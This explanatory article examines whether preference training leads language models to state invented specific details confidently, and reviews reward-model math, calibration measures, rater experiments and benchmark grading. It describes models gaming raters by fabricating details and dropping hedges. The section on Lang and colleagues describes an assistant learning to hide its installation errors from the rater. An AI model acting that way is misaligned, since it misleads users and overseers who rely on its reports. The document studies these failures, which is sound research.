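# Preference training and unsupported confident detail in language models

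## The question and how preference training works

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make it more likely to give answers that raters prefer. A rater can be a paid annotator, a user, or another language model used in place of people (an LLM judge). Before preference training, developers train the model to predict the next word across a vast collection of writing, so it can continue almost any text. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

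Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. But many questions people ask a chatbot do have a right answer, and the rater often doesn't know it. A rater who compares two replies about an obscure date has no correct date to check them against. The question is whether training on such judgements pushes models to state specific details with more confidence than their evidence supports.

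### A bridge and its opening date

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Ostrey Bridge opened. (This is an invented example of a small road bridge with a few lines about it somewhere on the web.) The chatbot replies, "The Ostrey Bridge opened on 14 May 1931." A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently in a new conversation. In three more conversations, the chatbot gives the dates 2 June, 30 August and 9 October, always with the year 1931.

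Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT for the birth date of a man named Mark Bils and got three different answers, 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates were wrong, but "1958" alone would have been correct.

The reply about the bridge has three properties that are easy to confuse. One is its specificity, or how narrowly it pins down the facts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure this by how far a claim shrinks the set of possibilities. For example, "born in London" narrows all people to those born in London. For the bridge, "1931" leaves 365 possible days, while "14 May 1931" leaves one. A date can never be more probable than the year that contains it, so each added detail makes the claim less likely to be true unless the speaker knows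 that detail.

Another property is how confident the reply sounds. The chatbot's reply is a flat statement, with no hedge such as "I think" or "perhaps" and no strengthener such as "I am sure."

A claim is supported if the model's knowledge or its sources justify it. The year looks well supported, unlike the day. An unsupported detail stays unsupported even if it happens to be true, so if the bridge did open on 14 May, the chatbot guessed correctly. Support is harder to measure than the other two, and researchers use different methods. Goren and colleagues use a program that searches Wikipedia and labels a claim unsupported if it finds evidence against the claim or no evidence. Others ask the model the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. These methods can give different results, because Wikipedia might confirm a day that the model only guessed, and a model might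 repeat the same false year every time.

Specificity and tone vary independently of each other, as four possible replies show:

| Reply | Specificity | Tone | Support in the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened on 14 May 1931." | day | flat | weak |
| "I think it opened on 14 May 1931." | day | hedged | weak |
| "It opened in 1931." | year | flat | strong |
| "I think it opened in 1931." | year | hedged | strong |

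Only the top row describes the problem at issue. A model can fix it in two different ways, by hedging the day or by giving only the year. More detailed replies are usually longer, so a rater who picks the full date over the bare year may be rewarding the detail, the extra length, or an air of competence. An experiment that changes all three together cannot separate their effects.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

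*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, and its method is still a good guide to preference training. The method starts with supervised fine-tuning, before anyone compares answers. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.

Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking can be split into pairs, six from four answers and 36 from nine. Other developers show raters two answers and ask them to compare the two on a graded scale. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. These pairs leave out the rater's reasons. In a made-up case that Lambert uses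 to illustrate ranking, the annotator prefers a longer reply to a bare "Paris". The longer reply adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, but the stored record would show only that one text was preferred to the other. Raters also disagree (InstructGPT's agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so the data average over different tastes.

Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

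$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores mean an even chance. If raters choose the full date over the bare year three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the fitted gap in score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$.

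This formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Truth can affect the scores only through the raters, to the extent that they know it or look it up. The comparisons also don't fully determine the scores, because only differences between scores count. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt fits the data equally well. They distinguish the learned score from the "true reward", the quality that developers want and that the score stands in for.

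Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that the same kind of reward model that scores answers during training can also act as an automatic judge when developers compare finished systems. If such models give higher scores to answers with unsupported dates, they could distort both the training and the test meant to catch the problem.

### Optimization, and the penalty for drifting

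In the last step of RLHF, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through about 31,000 prompts this way with no human labels. Left to itself, the process would chase whatever the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the goal is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

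$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model close to the answers on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are most reliable, and also preserves some variety in the model's answers.

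This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. This solution is optimal because the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

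In the bridge example, suppose the starting model gives a full date half the time and the bare year half the time, and the reward model scores every full date 1.1 points above the year. The reward model has no information about which day is right, so it scores all days alike. The formula multiplies the odds of a full date by $3^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives a full date 75% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 90% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$ nearly 99%. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become a near-universal habit in the model, even though no rater asked for one. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce chatbots that behave differently, as Lamparth and colleagues observe.

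*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) turns this into a general rule. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer can have or lack. Under light optimization, the trait becomes more common if the starting model's answers that have it earn a higher average reward than those that don't. Under heavy optimization, the average matters less, and a few answers with extreme scores can determine whether the trait becomes more or less common. The shift is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that already have the trait, so there is no shift toward full dates in a model that never gives them. The formula describes an ideal endpoint, which real training approximates only when it runs close to convergence with a flexible enough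 model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the same formula for the reward and trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Many current models go through one more stage after preference training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check replaces the learned judge. Every stage affects how the finished chatbot behaves, so its behaviour alone can't show what preference training contributed.

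### Calibration, and whose confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it assigns 80% confidence are true. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Confidence usually varies from answer to answer, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as

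$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ answers, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. Add to the example another 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. That bin's gap is 5 points, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 12.5 points. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so a timid model and a brash one can get the same score. A model can also reach an ECE of zero without being much use, by claiming 70% confidence in everything and being right 70% of the time. For that reason many studies add AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one.

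"Confidence" has more than one meaning, although the discussion so far has assumed only one. It can mean the probability that the model assigns to its own output. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compute this from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged so that a long answer isn't penalized for its length. The result depends on the text before the answer and on the answer's exact wording, so "14 May 1931" and "May 14th, 1931" each get their own value. Confidence can also mean how consistently the model gives the same answer when resampled, however that answer is worded. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, draw 20 more answers to the same question and subtract the fraction that contradict the original from one. If 17 of the 20 new answers put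 the bridge's opening on some other day of 1931, confidence in 14 May is 0.15, while confidence in the year is 1.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, for instance, for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. The model generates this statement the same way it generates any other text, and nothing forces the stated confidence to match the output probability.

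Most users never ask, so they form their own impression from the reply. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this impression human confidence, a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, based only on its language. A reader might infer 95% from the flat sentence about 14 May, though the model never stated that figure. The gap between that and a resampled confidence of 0.15 is 80 percentage points. Preference training could widen the gap just by removing the words "I think", without changing the output probabilities.

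### The hypothesis as a chain

The suspicion that preference training breeds unsupported detail is really a series of claims, and each of them could fail separately:

1. Raters favour unsupported detail. When neither reply comes with evidence, more of them pick "14 May 1931" than "1931". A clean test changes the detail and holds tone and length fixed.
2. Reward models learn this. They score the full date above the year even when the day is wrong, which researchers can check by swapping details in and out of otherwise identical answers.
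3. Optimization exploits it. Full dates become more common as training goes on, and more so as the penalty for drifting gets weaker.
4. The model's claims outrun its knowledge. It states more days, more flatly, with no matching gain in accuracy, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows.

The chain breaks at the first step if raters look up dates and penalise wrong ones, because the reward then favours giving only the year when the model is guessing. An overprecise chatbot doesn't prove that the chain holds, because the habit could predate preference training. Yona, Aharoni and Geva suspect that models sometimes favour formats common in their training text over accuracy, and reference works are full of complete dates. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would show whether the habit was already there.

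## Why a detailed guess can earn more than a cautious answer

Even if raters don't like falsehoods, guessing a date can score higher on average than answering cautiously if they like detail and miss some of the errors. We can calculate how much of each is needed with simple arithmetic.

### The expected reward of a guess

Suppose a chatbot can give either a specific answer or a vaguer one that is certainly true. The vaguer answer earns a reward of $c$. The specific answer is right with probability $p$, and if it is wrong, the rater notices with probability $d$. It earns $s$ unless the rater notices an error, which costs $L$. The chance that the rater catches an error is therefore $(1-p)d$, and the expected reward of the specific answer is

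$$s\,\big(1-(1-p)d\big) - L\,(1-p)d = s-(1-p)\,d\,(s+L).$$

A caught error costs $s+L$ in all, because the answer loses the reward it would have earned and incurs the penalty as well. The guess pays when its expected reward exceeds $c$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,d < \frac{s-c}{s+L}.$$

The right side is the highest risk of getting caught that the extra reward for detail can make up for.

With $s=1$, $c=0.6$ and $L=1$, that limit is 0.2. If the rater notices every error, guessing earns more on average than caution only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. The threshold falls to 0.6 if the rater notices half of the errors and to 0.2 if the rater notices a quarter. If the rater notices fewer than a fifth, the specific answer earns more on average even when it is certain to be wrong.

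For the Ostrey Bridge, resampling gave 14 May a confidence of 0.15. If that is also the chance that the date is right, the full date earns more on average than the year alone whenever raters notice fewer than about 24% of errors. Few raters would look up a small road bridge. If one in ten finds the real date, "14 May 1931" earns 0.83 on average and "1931" earns 0.6. A reward model that learned these averages would score the full date 0.23 higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal model's odds of giving a full date would be about ten times the starting model's.

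These values are illustrative, and only experiments on raters can supply real ones. The formula treats $p$ and $d$ as unrelated, although both are probably low for obscure facts, so the incentive to guess is likely to be strongest where the model knows least. A precise date might weaken that incentive, since a suspicious rater can look it up. Raters usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one, so a wrong date may lose nothing if the other answer also contains a wrong date. The formula also doesn't cover answers like "I think it was 14 May 1931", because it varies how specific an answer is but not how confident it sounds. Finally, $L$ is the rater's penalty, which may be much smaller than the loss to a user who relies on the wrong date.

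*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the stronger claim that RLHF produces confident fabrication by design because it creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". Under the formula, raising $p$ by 0.1 raises the expected reward by $0.1 \times d(s+L)$, which is 0.05 for a rater who notices a quarter of errors. Truth would carry no gradient only if raters never noticed errors. DeVilling offers examples and philosophical argument but no new experiment, and the weaker claim that raters reward truth too little to discourage guessing is easier to defend.

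### Why detail is worth more to a listener

The argument holds only if $s$ is larger than $c$. One reason to expect this is that detail is useful. Someone who needs to know when a bridge opened is helped more by the exact date than by the year alone. Another reason is that listeners may take detail as a sign that the speaker knows. If so, they might also check less, and $d$ would fall as $s$ rises.

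Psychologists studied the usefulness of detail long before chatbots. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the true number was 159, and said which estimate was better. Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that 90% chose "140–150", even though only "50–300" included the true number.

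These respondents knew about the error, so $d$ was 1, and they still preferred the narrow estimate. However, that estimate was close to the true value, and the alternative was almost useless. Yaniv and Foster propose that people trade accuracy against informativeness and judge an error relative to the precision claimed. They divide the distance between the true value and the middle of the estimate by the estimate's width. For "140–150" this gives 14/10, or 1.4. For "14 May 1931", if the bridge really opened on 2 September, it gives 111 days divided by one day, or 111. Their account therefore predicts that raters will judge an invented date harshly once they know the real one, so the incentive to invent a date for the bridge has to come mainly from errors that nobody notices.

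Precision can also make a claim more believable. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told people how long a project would take and asked for the earliest and latest dates it might finish. People gave narrower ranges when the same duration was expressed in finer units. Because only the wording changed, this is a fairly clean test of whether people treat specificity as a sign of accuracy, at least for durations.

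In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (Bell and Loftus, 1989), mock jurors read a summary of a robbery and murder trial. They found an eyewitness more credible when the testimony included trivial details, such as exactly which items a customer had bought, and these details also shifted their judgements of guilt. The jurors apparently treated memory for small things as evidence of memory for important ones. That is a reasonable inference about a person, but a language model can list the purchases without having any better evidence about the crime.

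People can judge a detailed claim to be more probable than a less detailed version of it, even though adding detail can never make a claim more probable. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% of respondents chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". In another test, professional forecasters gave an average probability of 0.14% to a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, while a separate group gave 0.47% to such a break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Far fewer people make this error when they estimate how many people out of 100 fit each description. The effect also depends on the details fitting a story. "14 May"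 fits a story about a bridge no better than "2 June", so the fallacy explains the appeal of invented causes and motives better than that of invented dates.

Human speakers respond to the same pressures. Yaniv and Foster's 1997 paper reports three studies, each with about 44 participants and the same 42 general-knowledge questions. When participants were asked for ranges they were 95% sure of, their ranges included the true answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide. Other participants chose a level of precision that felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and were right 55% of the time. They gave wider answers when they knew less, so the precision of their answers indicated how large their errors were likely to be. Only 1.8% of their answers missed by more than ten times the width they had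 claimed. A listener used to such speakers therefore has good reason to trust a precise date.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precise an answer to give. Those who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, because any answer they could be sure of would have been too vague to be worth giving. A "don't know" option let them avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one that was too vague.

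It is debatable whether such behaviour is a mistake. A comment under *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most interval studies don't reward participants in a way that makes honest intervals their best choice. Paying only for accuracy would encourage absurdly wide ranges, and paying for narrowness requires deciding how much to pay. Developers who train chatbots face the same problem, since a model that answered every question about a twentieth-century date with "some time in the twentieth century" would be accurate but useless.

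Yaniv and Foster also point out that a listener can appreciate an informative answer at once but usually learns only later whether it was accurate. This delay matters more in preference training, because the rater's judgment is recorded right away and normally isn't revised if an error surfaces later.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general proof of what goes wrong when raters can't see everything that matters. In their model, each episode has a true value $G$, but the rater sees only part of the episode, such as a log file. From this, the rater forms a belief about what happened and values the episode at $G_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G$ under that belief. The rater then chooses between episodes according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to $G_{\text{obs}}$. A reward model fitted to unlimited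 comparisons recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, so training maximizes how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

In the bridge example, the rater sees a date but not whether the language model had any evidence for it. Suppose a right date is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and the bare year 0.6. A rater who is 95% sure of the date values it at 0.90 and prefers it to the year. If the date is right only 15% of the time, it is actually worth −0.70 on average. This example extends Lang and colleagues' model, which leaves out cases in which an AI system shapes what the rater sees by reporting on its own work.

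They define an overestimation error $E^+$, the amount by which an episode looks better than it is, and an underestimation error $E^-$, the amount by which it looks worse. A policy (a way of behaving) shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the best policy, it has a higher average $E^+$ and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if, compared with the best policy, it has a lower average $E^-$ but is actually worse. "Deceptive" does not imply intention here. In the bridge example, the full date has an average overestimation error of about 1.6 and the bare year has none, so a model that switches to full dates shows deceptive inflation.

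Their main theorem says that if RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the learned policy must show at least one of these faults. The reason is short. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^{+} - \overline{E}^{-},$$

where the bars mark averages. The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy and a lower $J$. The difference has to come from somewhere, so either $\overline{E}^{+}$ has gone up or $\overline{E}^{-}$ has gone down.

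Two examples with a software assistant show both faults. In one, the assistant must install the CUDA package and can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater underestimates how likely hiding is, the assistant learns through RLHF to hide its errors. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater is too suspicious of this silence, the assistant learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. A chatbot might similarly pad its reply with reassurance about where its date came from.

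The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that a single rater has fixed values and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't choose this way but expect real problems to be at least as bad. The result also applies to DPO. The theorem gives no estimate of how often raters are misled or by how much, and the experiments use simulated raters in tiny environments.

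Lang and colleagues also tested telling the learning algorithm what the rater believes. In three of four simulated settings, an algorithm with that information found the best policy where ordinary RLHF did not, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. The information isn't always enough, because if two outcomes look identical to the rater, the algorithm can't learn from comparisons how the rater would value each one separately. An invented date and a documented one look identical to anyone who doesn't check. The discrepancy would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves, including how often it makes up a date, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

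### The same incentive in benchmarks

Benchmarks, like raters, put pressure on models to guess. They are fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models, and they usually come with an answer key, so the grader notices every error. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". In the formula above, this means $d=1$, $s=1$, $c=0$ and $L=0$, so a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero.

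In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under any right-or-wrong grading scheme, the best guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Declining always earns nothing, while at least one answer has some chance of earning a point. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams, writing "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing hallucinations (plausible falsehoods).

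Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, then answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper prints 2 as the penalty for 0.75, which is an error. At any of these thresholds, a chatbot with a 15% chance of naming the right day should decline to name one.

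A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

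The same paper tests a simple way to reduce guessing. A model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with this check. The middle column shows ordinary accuracy. For the last column, each question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with check | Score with stated penalty, without → with check |
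|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score under the stated penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is good evidence that finished models are overconfident. It can't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence, because the experiment changed the scoring rule and the check but not the training.

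Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty might still guess in ordinary conversation. They also sort answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", and a partial answer such as "1931" doesn't fit well into any of these. If the answer key requires the day, the year alone would get no credit, even though it is true and may be all the user needs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, would keep existing scores and publish a calibration score next to each one, which they regard as compatible with changing the scoring. They checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Publishing a calibration score would expose overconfidence, but guessing would still raise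 the accuracy score beside it.

Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The opening date of an obscure bridge is the same kind of fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework behind this result has no notion of truth beyond the training documents, so a true statement missing from them would count as a hallucination. That objection concerns the theory of pretraining and doesn't affect the argument about grading.

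Kalai and colleagues cite RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which is evidence against blaming raters for every false claim. Preference training could make a model repeat fewer popular myths and still reward it for inventing details, because raters can often recognize a popular myth, which makes $d$ high, but can seldom recognize a wrong opening date for a small bridge.

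## How human raters respond to confidence and hedging

The formula for the expected reward of a guess treated $d$, the share of errors that raters notice, as fixed, but $d$ could depend on the tone of the answer. A rater who reads "It opened on 14 May 1931" may be less inclined to check the date than one who reads "I think it opened on 14 May 1931". The rater may also prefer the unhedged sentence. Either effect would reward a model for dropping its hedges.

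### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how confidence and hedging affect human ratings. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. For some answers, they added one of four instructions that the raters never saw: to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to write with authority, as if the model knew the topic well, to use simple language, or to use complex language. One group of crowdworkers then scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. In all, they made about 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers.

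A hidden instruction could also change how many errors an answer really contains, so Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
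| complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked far fewer errors than the researchers did, although their guidelines asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The gap was widest for assertive answers. Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of $d$, which is 0.09 for assertive answers, 0.21 for ordinary ones and 0.57 for cautious ones. With the illustrative rewards used earlier ($s=1$, $c=0.6$, $L=1$), guessing in a cautious tone would raise the expected reward only if the guess had at least a 65% chance of being right. In an ordinary tone a 5% chance would be enough, and in an assertive tone guessing would raise the expected reward even if the guess was certain to be wrong.

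These estimates are uncertain because the 300 answers were spread over five conditions. With about 60 answers in each, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight answers. The crowdworkers may also have marked different answers than the researchers did. An error mark doesn't always mean that someone found an error. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers next to the wrong prompt. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, although a mismatched prompt can't make a true statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first decide an answer is bad and then assume it contains errors. If so, the crowdworkers may have marked more errors in cautious answers because they liked them less, in which case 0.57 overstates how well they checked.

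The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, and Hosking and colleagues attribute the answers' lower true error rate to this. Command 52B's cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin included a disclaimer that it had little knowledge of sloe gin, then described how to make regular gin instead. A rater who prefers a full recipe to that answer is responding to its content as well as its tone. Because the experiment changed confidence, detail and length together, the results don't show how much each one mattered.

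The best-known result from Hosking and colleagues is a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores, compared with 0.53 for complexity. They point out that the causation could run either way, since good answers may strike people as assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely. Crowdworkers judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was under the heading "Persuasiveness", and a good answer is often persuasive because it is good. The hidden instructions provide better evidence because the researchers controlled them. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores.

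Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same quality score, raters judged Llama 2 13B Chat more assertive than Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. This might mean that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. But the models also differ in size, training data and starting model, and both had some kind of preference training. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. More hopefully, Command 52B got a higher average quality score than Llama 2 (3.72 against 3.52) while sounding less assertive.

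### A penalty for hedging, but no reward for claiming certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, separated tone from content much more cleanly. They built a trivia game about little-known capital cities, with an AI helper. In the first version, 25 people in the United States each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of the helper's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the helper or look the answer up. Nobody saw an answer, so its specificity, length and accuracy could not affect the choice.

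The next table shows how often people relied on each kind of opening. The last column is the average score that a reward model gave the same kinds of wording. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained that model on preference data.

| Wording | People who relied on it | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| plain ("It's") | 86% | 4.03 |
| with a strengthener ("I'm certain it's") | 89% | 0.82 |
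| with a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | 9.5% | −1.86 |

People relied on a plain statement about as often as on an explicit claim of certainty. A chatbot that says "It opened on 14 May 1931" gets nearly as much trust as one that adds "I am certain", without claiming anything about its own knowledge.

The average for hedges covers a wide range of results, and many of the phrases in it contain two hedges in a row. Only 4% of participants relied on the answer after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 16% after "Maybe it's", 44% after "I think it's" and 64% after "I believe it's". So putting "I think" before the bridge's date might roughly halve reliance on the chatbot's answer.

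People may prefer a hedged answer even if they don't rely on it. Someone who decides to look up a capital, for example, may still be glad of the warning. Zhou and colleagues therefore also examined four preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used for its reward model, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, and hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of claimed certainty.

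The bias in these data is small. The percentages imply that texts with a hedge were chosen about 47% of the time. Optimization could still enlarge the bias. If the hedge itself caused the whole difference, it would lower the reward by about 0.12, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal model's odds of hedging would fall to about a third of the starting model's.

The reward model's preferences were far stronger than that. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording means odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of the plain wording. Perhaps the short replies in this test, built around a phrase such as "I think it's", were too unlike the training data for the scores to be reliable. The reward model also scored strengtheners 3.2 points below plain statements, whereas people in the game relied on the two almost equally. Both results suggest that a model trained on such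 preferences would learn to drop "I think" and would have little reason to add "I am sure".

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers contained no hedge, but only 2.1% were openly assertive.

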